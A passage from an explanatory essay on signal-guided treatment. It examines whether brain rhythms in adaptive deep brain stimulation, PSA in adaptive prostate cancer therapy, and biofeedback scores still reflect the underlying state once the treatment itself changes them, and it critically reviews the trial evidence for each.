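The other limit concerns the chest accelerometer, which appeared to perform best. The wrist sensors that supplied the reference scores are accelerometers too. When a patient sits still reading, both sensors will record slowness, whatever the state of the disease, and the comparison does not reward a brain signal for being unaffected by the reading. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap may explain part of the accelerometer's advantage. However, the wrist scores agree well with neurologists' ratings,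 and stimulation does not change how an accelerometer works. The result is decent evidence that the chest sensor is stable under stimulation, but weaker evidence that it measures the disease better than the brain signals do.

### Evidence that beta follows improvement

An earlier experiment seems to contradict the finding that stimulation weakens beta's link to symptoms. Feldmann, Lofredi and colleagues (2022), in *Toward therapeutic electrophysiology*, studied ten patients who had stopped their medication. They raised the stimulation in half-milliamp steps, recorded resting beta at each step, and measured how fast the patients could tap their fingers. At 2 milliamps, average beta power had fallen by nearly three-quarters and tapping speed had roughly doubled. Low beta accounted for about half of the variation in speed. When the stimulation stopped, beta returned to its old level, within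 13 seconds in most cases.

This is good evidence that beta is useful for finding an effective stimulation strength in the clinic. It is less informative about an adaptive loop, because stimulation was causing the changes in both quantities, and the misleading instrument in the dosing model would pass the same test.

The two results can both be right because the studies asked different questions. Feldmann and colleagues changed the stimulation while excluding the effects of medication, and beta tracked the improvement. Liu and colleagues studied patients on continuous stimulation whose symptoms varied with medication and daily life, and beta tracked those changes less well than it had before treatment. An adaptive controller needs beta to track the kind of changes Liu and colleagues studied, because its purpose is to respond to fluctuations that stimulation at a fixed strength leaves untreated.

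### Choosing a signal while the stimulator is on

If stimulation changes the signals, one response is to choose among them only after stimulation has started. Oehrn, Cernera and colleagues (2024) did this with four men in *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation versus conventional stimulation in Parkinson's disease*. According to NIH's *Self-adjusting brain pacemaker may help reduce Parkinson's disease symptoms* (2024), they had little choice, because stimulation had made the signal they expected to use undetectable. They searched recordings made during conventional stimulation for the signal that best distinguished periods of high and low dopamine.

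For all four men, the solution was to track a faster rhythm, in the gamma range of about 60 to 90 Hz, recorded from the subthalamic nucleus or the motor cortex. Dopamine strengthens this rhythm, and under stimulation it becomes *entrained*, locking to the pulses at half their rate, so with 130 pulses a second it appears at 65 Hz. Physics World's *Adaptive deep brain stimulation reduces Parkinson's disease symptoms* reports that the device gave less stimulation while medication was active, to avoid excess movement, and more as the medication wore off.

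The men then alternated between adaptive and conventional stimulation at home, switching every two to seven days without being told which they were getting. Their most bothersome remaining symptom improved by roughly 50% with adaptive stimulation. The blinding was imperfect because three of the four could often guess which treatment was on, and they attributed this to feeling better.

In *Stimulation-Entrained Gamma-Driven Adaptive DBS Improves Motor Diary Reports of Symptom Fluctuations*, Hammer, Cernera and colleagues (2025) report a double-blind follow-up that used a standard symptom diary. Two men received either gamma-driven adaptive stimulation or conventional stimulation, randomly assigned each week for eight weeks. With adaptive stimulation, one gained 2.2 hours a day of good movement without troublesome dyskinesia, and the other gained 1.7. The second man also had slightly more time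 with bothersome dyskinesia, about 0.4 hours a day. These results are encouraging, but they come from very few people, and the researchers had selected the signals for each patient individually.

Choosing the control signal from recordings made during stimulation avoids relying on a rhythm that the treatment will suppress, but the signal can still depend on the treatment. Entrained gamma is an extreme case because it exists only in response to the stimulator's pulses. In *Subthalamic deep brain stimulation induces finely-tuned gamma oscillations* (2021), Wiest, Tinkhauser and colleagues recorded 14 patients after a night without medication and found that stimulation alone could create the gamma rhythm, without dyskinesia, in about a third of cases. A controller programmed to treat this rhythm as a sign of plentiful dopamine would reduce stimulation in a patient who was short of dopamine.

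Lucas's objection to economic models applies here as well. A signal chosen under constant stimulation has been shown to work only under that policy, whereas an adaptive device changes the strength of stimulation through the day. The home trials suggest that gamma still worked under adaptive stimulation in the few patients who tried it. Some patients lack the signal altogether, however, and Mathiopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Gamma entrainment induced by deep brain stimulation as a biomarker*, found no entrainment in four of 19.

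### A larger trial at home

The largest test of adaptive stimulation at home is ADAPT-PD, a trial of a beta-guided device made by Medtronic. Bronte-Stewart, Beudel and colleagues (2025) report in *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* that the trial enrolled 68 people already stable on continuous stimulation. Eleven dropped out at the start because they lacked a usable beta signal, mostly because of artefacts or a weak rhythm. Forty people tried the dual-threshold mode for a month and 35 the single-threshold mode, and 30 of these people tried both.

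The participants kept diaries of their good hours, when their symptoms were under control and they had no troublesome dyskinesia. A participant counted as a success if they lost less than two good hours a day on adaptive stimulation compared with continuous stimulation, and a mode passed if at least half of its participants succeeded. The success rate was 91% in the dual-threshold mode and 79% in the single-threshold mode. These results are less impressive than they appear, because someone who lost an hour and a half of good time every day would still count as a success, and the investigators set the two-hour limit after the trial had begun.

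Average changes are a better measure of benefit. Koeglsperger and colleagues report an average gain of about 1.4 good hours a day in the dual-threshold mode, with a spread of 3 hours around it. Medtronic's *ADAPT-PD clinical trial overview* gives 1.3 hours for that mode and 0.6 for the single-threshold mode. In the dual-threshold mode, 22 patients did better and 13 did worse, while in the single-threshold mode 13 did better and 16 did worse. Participants knew when they had moved from continuous to adaptive stimulation, and Medtronic acknowledges that the trial cannot show that adaptive stimulation is superior.

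The diary is an audit measure, unlike the main scores in the propofol trials, so this is a better test of drift. If stimulation had made beta uninformative, patients might well have lost many good hours under adaptive control, but on average they did not. However, clinicians had set a minimum strength for each patient that still gave acceptable relief, as well as a maximum, and these limits restricted the harm a poor signal could do. ADAPT-PD also did not test stimulation that varied between the same limits regardless of beta, like the random stimulation in the early hospital tests, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from following the signal.

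Koeglsperger and colleagues report that about 45% of patients preferred adaptive stimulation even though their diaries recorded fewer good hours with it than with continuous stimulation. They suggest that these patients may have valued steadier symptoms, fewer side effects at particular times of day, or a greater sense of control. Enthusiasm for a new treatment could also have contributed, as could errors in the diaries, which covered only a few days before each assessment. If the preferences do reflect real benefits, good hours are an incomplete proxy for what patients want from treatment. Of the 45 people who reached the evaluation stage, 44 chose to continue with adaptive stimulation. About two-thirds of those in the long-term follow-up reported smaller symptom fluctuations, but their quality-of-life scores did not change.

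## Prostate cancer treatment guided by a blood marker

Most prostate cancers depend on androgens, the group of hormones that includes testosterone. Once the cancer has spread, doctors usually start by using drugs or surgery to stop the testicles from making testosterone. This works for a while, but nearly all such tumours start growing again, often because some of the cancer cells have begun to make testosterone themselves. The drug abiraterone blocks an enzyme these cells need to make it. Tumours become resistant to abiraterone too, and in a large trial of continuous treatment, scans showed the cancer advancing again after a median of 16.5 months.

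Between scans, doctors track the disease with a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that both healthy and cancerous prostate cells release. PSA is the signal, and the drug abiraterone is the intervention. The hidden state is the amount of living tumour and how much of it resists the drug.

### Leaving drug-sensitive cells alive

Doctors normally give the highest dose of a drug that a patient can tolerate and continue until the drug stops working. This removes most of the drug-sensitive cancer cells and leaves their space and nutrients to resistant cells, which can then multiply quickly. Biologists call this competitive release.

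*Adaptive therapy* pauses the drug while many sensitive cells are still alive. Resistant cells usually have fewer resources for growth, because they use some to protect themselves from the drug. During a pause, the sensitive cells should therefore outgrow the resistant ones and limit their growth. The tumour grows during the pause, but it should still consist mostly of cells that the drug can treat.

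*Integrating evolutionary dynamics into treatment of metastatic castrate-resistant prostate cancer* (Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2017) describes the first clinical trial of this idea (NCT02415621), at the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida. Only men whose PSA had halved on abiraterone could join. Each man took the drug daily until his PSA fell below half its level before treatment, then stopped until it returned to the original level. A man who began with a PSA of 40 would stop just below 20 and restart at 40. The men had blood tests about every four weeks and scans every 12 weeks, and they stayed on the treatment that suppresses testosterone from the testicles.

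### Less PSA from the same cells

Androgens stimulate prostate cancer cells to make PSA, so a drug that lowers androgens can lower PSA without killing cancer cells. Gleave, Hsieh and colleagues (1992) showed this in mice carrying human tumours, in *Serum prostate specific antigen levels in mice bearing human prostate LNCaP tumors*. PSA normally tracked tumour volume closely, with a correlation of 0.94. But castrating the mice cut PSA up to eightfold, and giving them androgen raised it up to 20-fold, with no matching change in tumour volume. Castration caused no detectable cell death.

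Suppose a tumour has 100 cells, each contributing one unit of PSA. Abiraterone could lower the reading to 50 by killing half the cells or by halving the amount of PSA each cell produces.

| What happened | Living cells | PSA per cell | PSA reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Half the cells died | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Every cell survived but makes half as much | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |

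The Moffitt rule stops the drug at about this point whether half the cells died or all of them survived. If they all survived, the man begins the pause in treatment with twice as much cancer as the reading suggests. This is a changed relation, in the terms used earlier, because the same number of cells gives a lower reading.

The pause is a washout that can help distinguish the two explanations. If the cells had only been making less PSA, the reading should return to 100 as their androgen supply recovers, even if the tumour doesn't grow. If half of them died, the reading can recover only as fast as the survivors multiply. In a later analysis, the Moffitt team estimated from rising PSA before treatment that sensitive cells increase by about 1.56% a day. At that rate, the reading from a half-sized tumour would be 56 after a week and 77 after four weeks, and would take about 45 days to return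 to 100. Monthly blood tests would often miss the difference, especially if some cells had died and others had been making less PSA, or if the androgen supply recovered slowly. Scans at the start and end of the pause would help, but most of the men in the trial had cancer in their bones, where changes in size are hard to measure.

The trial provides some indirect evidence that cells died. Its cycles lasted from three months to more than a year, and three of the first 11 men took less than a quarter of the standard amount of abiraterone. A quick recovery in PSA per cell could not by itself produce such long pauses. In those men, at least, much of the fall in PSA was probably due to loss of tumour.

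The effect may also be weaker in these patients than in Gleave and colleagues' mice. *Evaluation of androgen-induced effects*, a study of two other human tumours in mice, measured PSA per cubic millimetre of tumour. Castration reduced it sharply in the androgen-sensitive tumour but not in the resistant one. A CancerNetwork review likewise describes the androgen effect as much less of a concern once tumours are growing despite very low testosterone in the blood, as they are in men who take abiraterone at this stage. But abiraterone works by stopping these tumours from making their own androgens, so the cells that respond to it are probably still sensitive to androgens, and their PSA output could still fall.

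The effect may not last, either. In Gleave and colleagues' study, tumours that had spent more than three weeks in castrated mice again secreted about as much PSA as before. A doctor who saw such a rise during treatment could mistake it for renewed tumour growth.

### A different mix of cells

Treatment can also change which cells make up the tumour. *The effect of tumor composition on the success of adaptive therapy* (Salvioli, Vandelaer and colleagues, 2024) cites laboratory experiments in which androgen-dependent cells secreted ten times as much PSA as androgen-independent cells descended from them.

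For example, suppose that a sensitive cell makes one unit of PSA and a resistant cell makes a tenth of a unit. A tumour with 90 sensitive and 10 resistant cells gives a reading of 91, which becomes the level for restarting treatment. Some cycles later, half the cells are resistant. The average cell now makes 0.55 units, so the reading doesn't return to 91 until the tumour has about 165 cells. If all the cells were resistant, it wouldn't return to 91 until there were 910. As the share of resistant cells rose, each new round of treatment would start at the same PSA reading but with a larger tumour.

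Experiments with human tumours have shown shifts of this kind. *Systematic dissection of phenotypic, functional, and tumorigenic heterogeneity of human prostate cancer cells* reports that cells making little or no PSA formed about 21% of a tumour grown in normal male mice. In mice without normal male androgen levels, their share rose to about 50% after two months and 89% after about two years. *Longitudinal tracking of subpopulation dynamics and molecular changes during LNCaP cell castration* reports that PSA-making cells had almost disappeared from cell cultures after nine months without androgen signalling, but remained in untreated cultures.

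When researchers moved tumours from the mice long deprived of androgens back into normal males, the share of PSA-making cells rose again. Some cells may have been switching PSA production off and on, or one population may have been outgrowing the other. A pause in treatment will restore the reading fairly quickly if cells switch, but a pause of a few weeks will not bring back the old mix if resistant cells have replaced sensitive ones.

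### The model behind the rule

Zhang and colleagues based their rule on a model with three kinds of cancer cell: cells that need testosterone from elsewhere, cells that make their own, and cells that do not need it and therefore resist abiraterone. The kinds compete for limited space and nutrients, and abiraterone shrinks the population of testosterone-makers that the tumour can support. For their final analysis, Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone*, merged both testosterone-dependent kinds into a single sensitive population. The number of resistant cells, R, then changes as follows:

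growth of R = r × R × (1 − (R + a × S) ÷ 10,000)

Here r is the resistant cells' maximum growth rate, S is the number of sensitive cells, and 10,000 is an arbitrary limit on the tumour's size. The strength of the competition, a, is how strongly a sensitive cell holds back the resistant population compared with a resistant cell. With 100 resistant and 2,000 sensitive cells, if a is 2, the bracket is 0.59, so the resistant cells grow at 59% of their maximum rate. If a is 6, the bracket is negative and their number falls.

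Before the trial, the team had assumed a value of about 2, which meant that treatment would fail after 2 to 20 cycles. Fitting the model to the patients' PSA gave about 6. With that value, a few well-timed cycles could nearly eliminate the resistant cells, and the cycling could in theory continue indefinitely.

That estimate depends on how PSA relates to the number of cells. The 2017 model uses a very simple rule:

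change in PSA per time step = total number of cells − 0.5 × PSA

In the model, every cell makes one unit of PSA per time step, whatever its kind, and half of the PSA in the blood disappears each step. When the tumour is stable, PSA therefore settles at twice the number of cells. Zhang and colleagues chose this rule because nobody knew the true relation. In 2022 they kept the assumption that all kinds of cell make roughly equal amounts, and acknowledged that it could introduce errors if it was badly wrong.

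### Relaxing the assumption of equal PSA

Salvioli and colleagues varied each cell type's share of PSA production in the three-cell model. They simulated the Moffitt rule and continuous treatment in three typical patients, who began with almost no resistant cells, a few, or many. They measured how long resistant cells took to become the majority. The table gives these times in the model's time units.

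| Treatment and source of PSA | Virtually no resistant cells | A few | Many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous treatment | 4,075 | 202 | 59 |
| Adaptive, all kinds contribute equally | 4,596 | 382 | Never pauses |
| Adaptive, only cells needing outside testosterone | 5,374 | 497 | Never pauses |
| Adaptive, only testosterone-making cells | 4,665 | 499 | 171 |
| Adaptive, only resistant cells | Never pauses | Never pauses | Never pauses |

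"Never pauses" means that PSA did not halve before the resistant cells took over, so the patient received continuous treatment. Whenever the rule produced a pause, it delayed the takeover. The 2017 assumption of equal production gave the smallest improvement of the cases in which a pause occurred, so it did not make the rule look especially good.

The rule fails completely when only resistant cells make PSA, because the drug then cannot lower the reading. This case is unlikely, because the tenfold difference found in the laboratory is in the opposite direction. But PSA can also mislead when sensitive cells make nearly all of it. In the simulations where only testosterone-making cells produced PSA, it could keep responding to treatment after resistant cells had become the majority. A doctor would see the expected falls and recoveries even though the strategy had already failed.

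These results make the rule look fairly robust to differences between cells, but they all come from one model in which sensitive cells hold back resistant ones. Salvioli and colleagues also kept each cell type's PSA output fixed throughout treatment and left open whether it changes over time. Their simulations therefore do not cover the case in which abiraterone makes every surviving cell produce less PSA.

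### What the PSA curves leave open

PSA readings alone cannot determine the number of cells in such a model. If each cell made half as much PSA, and the tumour and its size limit were both twice as large, the PSA curve would be the same. This ambiguity doesn't affect dosing as long as the output per cell stays constant, because the rule compares each reading only with the patient's own starting level. But if the output changes during treatment, a fit that assumes constant output will count lower production as cell death.

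Models that disagree about which cells make PSA can fit the same data. The rival model in *Range-Bounded Adaptive Therapy in Metastatic Prostate Cancer* (Brady-Nicholls and Enderling, 2022) treated cancer stem cells as the resistant population and assumed that only sensitive cells make PSA. It also reproduced the PSA curves of 16 men from the Moffitt trial. An earlier identifiability analysis, which tested which parameters the data could determine, had found that using the same rates of PSA production and decay for all patients changed the results little. This simplifies the model, but it is not evidence that patients really have the same rates, or that a patient's rates stay constant when he starts the drug.

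The Moffitt team's model fitted most patients well but three poorly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that PSA may relate differently to tumour size in those men, or that their tumours may grow or compete differently. Letting more parameters vary between patients improved the fit, but the team rejected this because a model with so many adjustable parameters can fit almost anything.

### Results of the pilot trial

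In the final results, the team compared 17 men on adaptive therapy with 16 men who had taken abiraterone continuously at the same centre.

| Outcome | Adaptive | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Median time until scans showed progression | 33.5 months | 14.3 months |
| Median survival | 58.5 months | 31.3 months |
| Patients alive at the time of the report | 7 of 17 | 0 of 16 |

Four of the men on adaptive therapy were still cycling without progression after 53 to 70 months. On average, the adaptive group spent 46% of their time in the trial off abiraterone.

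Scans and survival are both audit measures, so a change in what PSA indicates could not by itself produce these results. In the propofol pump trials, by contrast, the main scores came from the same index that controlled the dose. If PSA had been a very poor guide to treatment under the Moffitt rule, the adaptive group should have done worse, unless other differences between the groups hid the harm.

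Such differences are the trial's main weakness, because the team did not assign patients to groups at random. The men in the comparison group met the entry requirements, including a halving of PSA, but had chosen continuous treatment. Mistry (2021), in *On the reporting and analysis of a cancer evolutionary adaptive dosing trial*, criticised the interim report on the first 11 men for leaving out blood measurements known to predict how patients fare on abiraterone, such as haemoglobin and the enzyme lactate dehydrogenase. He also objected that the report compared these men with 546 men from an earlier trial who had not needed to respond to abiraterone before joining. He concluded that patients should stay on continuous treatment until a randomised trial showed otherwise.

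The team conceded much of this in *Response to Mistry* (Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021), calling both comparison groups "imperfect controls". They also published details of individual patients, which showed that the two Moffitt groups were similar in starting PSA, tumour grade and where the cancer had spread. Haemoglobin was above 10 in all the men, but doctors had not routinely measured lactate dehydrogenase in the comparison group. The reply makes an obvious imbalance less likely, but with so few patients, an unmeasured one could still account for part of the benefit.

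The way the trial counted progression may also have favoured adaptive therapy. If scans showed growth during a pause, a man in the adaptive group could restart abiraterone and stay in the trial. Only progression on the drug ended his participation. Men on continuous treatment had no pauses, so their first progression counted. This could have lengthened the recorded time to progression in the adaptive group, but it would not explain the difference in survival.

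### When checking the signal delays the pause

If a few good cycles can nearly eliminate resistant cells, most of the men should have done better. Zhang and colleagues blame overtreatment. The protocol required a scan to confirm each response, but scans took place only every three months. Some men therefore stayed on abiraterone for weeks or months after their PSA had halved, even when it had fallen below 10% of its starting level. In the simulations, this extra treatment killed too many sensitive cells and let the resistant ones take over, while restarting the drug late did little harm.

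This result complicates checking PSA against an independent measure, because waiting for the check may have shortened the benefit. But the simulations assume that a PSA below 10% means fewer than 10% of the cells were left. If abiraterone also reduced the amount of PSA each cell produced, more sensitive cells survived than the model assumes, and the delays may have done less damage.

The same uncertainty affects proposals to change the thresholds. Simulations by Zhang and colleagues support stopping treatment after PSA falls by only 20%, which would preserve more of the drug-sensitive cells. But a drug that cut PSA production by 20% could trigger that threshold before it had killed any cells. The theory of adaptive therapy suggests that stopping too early carries less risk of resistance than stopping too late, but it would leave the patient with a larger tumour. In simulations by Brady-Nicholls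 and Enderling, letting PSA rise well above its starting level before treatment delayed progression in 11 of 16 men. They warn that waiting could allow new metastases or bone pain in men whose PSA is already high.

### Cancer that spreads without a rise in PSA

A much larger randomised trial, ARAMIS, gives some idea of how hormone treatment changes what PSA indicates in patients. It tested darolutamide, which blocks the androgen receptor, in 1,509 men whose cancer had not visibly spread. Morgans, Wallis and colleagues (2026), in *Disease progression patterns and association of prostate-specific antigen level with risk of progression*, looked back at how PSA levels had changed before metastases appeared.

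Metastases developed in 130 of the 955 men on darolutamide and 158 of the 554 on placebo. PSA had not risen beforehand in 35% of those cases on darolutamide and 23% on placebo. The men who developed metastases had begun the trial with similar PSA levels in both groups, but their median PSA around the time of metastasis was 17 ng/ml on darolutamide and 48 ng/ml on placebo. A PSA of 17 was therefore more worrying in a man on darolutamide than in one on placebo.

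This would be expected if the drug makes each cancer cell produce less PSA or favours cells that produce little of it. It does not prove either explanation, because Morgans and colleagues compared only men whose cancer had spread. Darolutamide prevented or delayed many metastases, so the cancers that spread anyway may have been unusual from the start. Metastasis without a PSA rise was also no more common overall with the drug, occurring in 4.7% of all the men on darolutamide and 6.5% of those on placebo. Morgans and colleagues recommend regular scans as well as PSA tests.

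### Randomised trials and other markers

The closest completed randomised comparison, a trial of standard hormone therapy at an earlier stage of the disease, found neither intermittent nor continuous treatment superior after a median follow-up of 9.8 years. Zhang and colleagues reply that this was not adaptive therapy as they define it, because patients had eight months of continuous treatment first and paused only if their PSA fell below 4 ng/ml. In the team's simulations, almost no sensitive cells remained by then. That explanation is plausible, but it comes from the model that the new trials need to test.

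ANZadapt directly tests the Moffitt rule. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Phase II Randomised Controlled Trial of Patient-specific Adaptive vs. Continuous Abiraterone*, the plan was to randomise 168 men in the Netherlands and Australia. Half would take abiraterone or a similar drug, enzalutamide, every day, and the other half would pause treatment when PSA had fallen by more than 50% and restart when it returned to baseline. The sponsor's trial page, ANZUP's *ANZadapt*, lists the study as in follow-up. Randomisation should address Mistry's main objection, but a better outcome with adaptive therapy would not show that PSA still reflected the state of the cancer as it had before treatment, because a rule can work even when its signal is flawed.

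Other blood tests could help with that question. *Clinical Applications of Liquid Biopsy in Prostate Cancer* (Ionescu, Zhang and Wang, 2022) reviews tests for whole cancer cells and fragments of tumour DNA in the blood. They can help interpret an early "flare", in which dying cancer cells release PSA and the reading rises although the treatment is working. Under the Moffitt rule, a flare would delay the pause. The rise in PSA is less alarming if the count of cancer cells in the blood stays stable or drops to zero.

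Neither test could simply replace PSA, because only about half of patients at this stage reach the usual threshold of five cancer cells in 7.5 ml of blood, and tumour DNA is detectable in 43% to 82%. For future trials, Zhang and colleagues plan to keep PSA as the trigger for pausing treatment while monitoring testosterone and checking tumour DNA for changes to the androgen receptor gene. Such changes could be a warning sign of resistance during a cycle in which PSA still falls and recovers as expected.

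## Biofeedback, where the user learns to move the signal

Biofeedback uses signals that people can change by trying, unlike the PSA level of a man taking abiraterone. A sensor measures something in the body, such as the heartbeat or the brain's electrical activity, and software turns the measurement into a sound, a picture or a score. The user tries different things and learns which ones produce good feedback. When the signal comes from the brain, people usually call the method neurofeedback.

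The Muse headband, a consumer device for meditation, is a typical example. Its electrodes record EEG from the front and sides of the head, and software classifies the user's state as calm or active. The user hears soothing sounds during calm moments and rain or a storm during active ones, and over many sessions learns to avoid the storm sounds. The hidden state is how settled the user's mind is, the signal is the calm rating, and the intervention is the sound. Bose (2026) points out in *Why Meditation Wearables Fail* that drowsiness, a mild feeling of detachment or a certain jaw position can also produce a calm rating.

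### Habituation, shortcuts and failed transfer

Suppose a headband plays a tone when it detects that the user's mind has wandered. In the first week, the user refocuses eight times out of ten. A month later, the user has grown used to the tone and refocuses only three times out of ten. This fading response to a repeated cue is called *habituation*. The headband may still detect wandering as well as before. A new tone should bring the response back for a while, which would not happen if the user were simply tired.

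Another user might discover the shortcut of tensing the jaw to keep the headband silent. A third might really get better at noticing a wandering mind, but only while wearing the headband. Psychologists would say that this skill does not *transfer*.

| What happens | Does the rating improve? | Does attention improve with the device? | Does it improve without the device? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | At first, then it slips back | At first, then it slips back | Not necessarily |
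| Shortcut | Yes | No | No |
| Learning that does not transfer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Learning that transfers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The rating improves whether the user really learns or takes the shortcut, but only the shortcut changes what the rating means. The device's log can't show which one happened. If the device also recalibrates itself during training, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the user.

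*An Active Inference perspective on Neurofeedback Training* (Annicchiarico, Lotte and Mattout, 2025) suggests that whether a skill transfers depends on what the user has learned. Users who have learned how mental actions change their own state, or which bodily sensations go with a good score, can carry on without the score, while those who have learned only what to do when it drops have nothing to react to.

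### Slow breathing and heart-rate variability

The heart speeds up a little during each breath in and slows during each breath out. This fluctuation, called respiratory sinus arrhythmia, comes mainly from the vagus nerve, which slows the heart and becomes less active as a person inhales. Researchers often use the size of the fluctuation to estimate *vagal tone*, the nerve's overall influence on the heart. Several biofeedback devices reward a larger or more regular fluctuation as a sign of calm.

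But vagal tone differs from the fluctuation. *Publication guidelines for human heart rate and heart rate variability studies* (Quigley, Gianaros and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a typical 40-year-old, whose heart would beat 100 times a minute without any nerve signals. With them, it beats about 71 times, almost entirely because of the vagus nerve. Vagal tone brings the average down. The fluctuation is how far the rate moves above and below 71 with each breath, and it depends heavily on how the person breathes.

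Breathing about six times a minute makes the fluctuation especially large because of resonance. When blood pressure rises, a reflex called the baroreflex slows the heart, and the pressure falls again a few seconds later. This delay gives the system a natural rhythm of about one cycle every ten seconds, or 0.1 hertz. At six breaths a minute, each breath also takes ten seconds, so it adds to the rhythm, like well-timed pushes on a swing. The best rate varies between people. According to *A Practical Guide to Resonance Frequency Assessment for Heart Rate Variability Biofeedback*, trainers find it by testing rates from 6.5 down to 4.5 breaths a minute, in steps of half a breath.

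Suppose, with invented numbers, that the 40-year-old's heart rate moves between 69 and 73 at 15 breaths a minute, and between 63 and 79 at six. The fluctuation has quadrupled, from 4 beats to 16, but the average is still 71, so there is no sign that vagal tone has risen. The slow breathing itself has raised the score, so this is a direct signal effect. Bose, who has used one of these devices, notes that someone can earn a high score for breathing while planning their shopping.

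The physiological evidence supports the distinction. Among people breathing normally, Kollai and Mizsei (1990) found a correlation of 0.61 between the fluctuation and the vagus nerve's control of the heart. Vagal control therefore accounted for only about 37% of the differences between people in the fluctuation. Adding the length and depth of each person's breaths raised the figure to about 86%. Grossman and Taylor (2007), in *Toward understanding respiratory sinus arrhythmia*, also warn that breathing can distort the measure and that the fluctuation does not always track vagal tone. They still consider the fluctuation a reasonable measure of vagal tone in many cases, provided researchers allow for these problems.

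Holding breathing constant removes much of the difficulty. When Grossman and colleagues had 12 healthy men breathe at a controlled pace during various tasks, the fluctuation in heart rate tracked even fairly small changes in vagal tone. Quigley and colleagues report that ordinary changes of two or three breaths a minute have only modest effects. But they note that calming breathing exercises change breathing so much that the usual interpretation becomes doubtful. Heart-rate variability can therefore be a fair guide to a person's vagal tone until that person learns to raise the variability by breathing slowly.

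Researchers can try to correct for breathing statistically, but this is controversial. *Heart Rate Variability and Cardiac Vagal Tone in Psychophysiological Research* argues that breathing and heart-rate variability may have a common basis, in which case a routine correction could remove part of the effect researchers want to measure. A common heart-rate variability score counts only fluctuations between 0.12 and 0.40 hertz, or 7.2 to 24 breaths a minute. Six breaths a minute falls just below that range, so breathing at that pace can lower this score while raising total variability.

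Slow breathing might still be good for people, whatever it does to vagal tone. Advocates say large fluctuations exercise the baroreflex, which would make the fluctuations part of the treatment as well as a signal. Bose, despite his criticisms, calls this the best-supported form of biofeedback for stress and cites meta-analyses that found moderate benefits for stress and anxiety.

In *Effect of coherent breathing on mental health and wellbeing*, Fincham, Strauss and Cavanagh (2023) tested whether the slow pace itself matters. They randomly assigned 400 people to breathe along with an audio guide at either 5.5 breaths a minute or 12, close to a normal resting rate, for about ten minutes a day over four weeks. The recordings were otherwise identical, and both groups found them equally credible. On a 42-point scale, average stress fell from 15.7 to 12.7 with slow breathing and from 15.6 to 12.6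 with the normal pace.

This is strong evidence that the pace added little for these volunteers. It is weaker evidence against biofeedback, since nobody wore a sensor or trained at their own resonance rate. The trial also had no untreated group, so it can't show whether paced breathing helped at any speed or whether stress would have fallen anyway.

### Alpha waves in the 1970s

Since the early days of biofeedback, people have argued over what it trains. Alpha waves in the EEG are strongest when someone is awake with their eyes closed. In the 1960s the psychologist Joe Kamiya used feedback to teach volunteers to raise and lower their alpha, and many described high alpha as calm and pleasant. By the early 1970s, enthusiasts were promoting alpha training as a quick way to reach a meditative state.

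Looking at things suppresses alpha, and experiments soon suggested that people raised it simply by ceasing to look. In 1973 David Paskewitz and Martin Orne reported that volunteers who trained in total darkness did not raise their alpha above its resting level. Those who trained in dim light did raise it, but only back towards that level. William Plotkin's experiments a few years later indicated that people controlled alpha mainly through their eyes, and that the "alpha experience" came more from expectation and setting than from the waves. When Orne and Paskewitz warned trained volunteers that they might receive electric shocks, the volunteers became anxious and their hearts sped up, but their alpha did not fall.

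Kamiya and his colleague James Hardt objected that many of the critics' training sessions had been too short and their measures of alpha too crude. In 1978 they reported that, with longer training, anxious volunteers became less anxious as their alpha rose and more anxious as it fell. Volunteers with little anxiety were better at controlling alpha, but their anxiety did not change with it. The result suggests that alpha training may help some people, but someone who knows whether they are trying to raise or lower alpha may also expect to feel different.

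In a more recent experiment, learning to control the signal did not always improve performance. *Efficacy, Trainability, and Neuroplasticity of SMR vs. Alpha Rhythm Shooting Performance Neurofeedback* (Gong, Nan and colleagues, 2020) describes a study that randomly divided 45 people into three groups. One group trained the alpha rhythm, and another trained the sensorimotor rhythm, which comes from brain areas involved in movement. According to the editorial *High Performance Cognition*, both groups learned to alter their EEG. Shooting improved after sensorimotor training but got slightly worse after alpha training.

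### Real feedback, sham feedback and silence

Researchers give some participants *sham* feedback, which looks or sounds real but follows their own signal only partly or not at all. This controls for the participants' expectations, their effort and the time they spend in the laboratory.

Some of the best evidence for neurofeedback comes from such comparisons. In *Neurofeedback-induced desynchronization of sensorimotor rhythm elicits pre-movement downregulation of intracortical inhibition*, Muraoka, Iwama and Ushiba (2024) report a double-blind trial in which 24 people used feedback to learn to suppress the sensorimotor rhythm by imagining movement. Real feedback shortened their reaction times in a simple task. *Enhanced human sensorimotor integration via self-modulation of the somatosensory activity* reports that people who received real feedback gained better control of their brain signals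 and a better balance of speed and accuracy in touch-typing. Claims about these modest, specific skills, which are closely related to the trained brain activity, are easier to test than a general claim about calm.

A 2019 flight-simulator experiment shows that even when feedback works, its benefit can be hard to explain. Sixteen people steered a virtual aircraft through rings that shrank every 30 seconds, and a flight ended when they missed a ring or reached 90 seconds. Because too much arousal makes pilots overcorrect, participants on some flights heard a heartbeat whose loudness followed an EEG estimate of their arousal. On other flights they heard a sham version or nothing, and the condition was assigned at random for each flight. On the hard course, they flew about seven seconds longer with real feedback than in silence. Their heart-rate variability also rose and their pupils shrank,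 which suggested that the feedback had calmed them.

Natarajan and Sajda (2026) later re-examined the recordings in *Multimodal Physiological Decoding Reveals Individualized Arousal Dynamics in Closed-Loop Neurofeedback*, training a new model to estimate arousal from heart rate, breathing, sweating and pupil size. Given one moment from an easy part of a flight and one from a harder part, the model would rank them correctly 93% of the time, compared with about 80% for the original EEG method. Participants also performed best when estimated arousal was moderate, as theories of arousal predict. Yet estimated arousal did not differ significantly between real feedback, sham feedback and silence, either from moment to moment or in each flight's average and peak.

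Natarajan and Sajda conclude that feedback helped people control their arousal at critical moments, such as the approach to a small ring, without lowering it overall. That could be right, but they had too little data to test it. Feedback might instead have helped people concentrate or steer, with little effect on arousal. With only 16 people, the study could also have missed a small overall reduction. And because the researchers trained their model to recognise small rings, the model may partly measure task difficulty.

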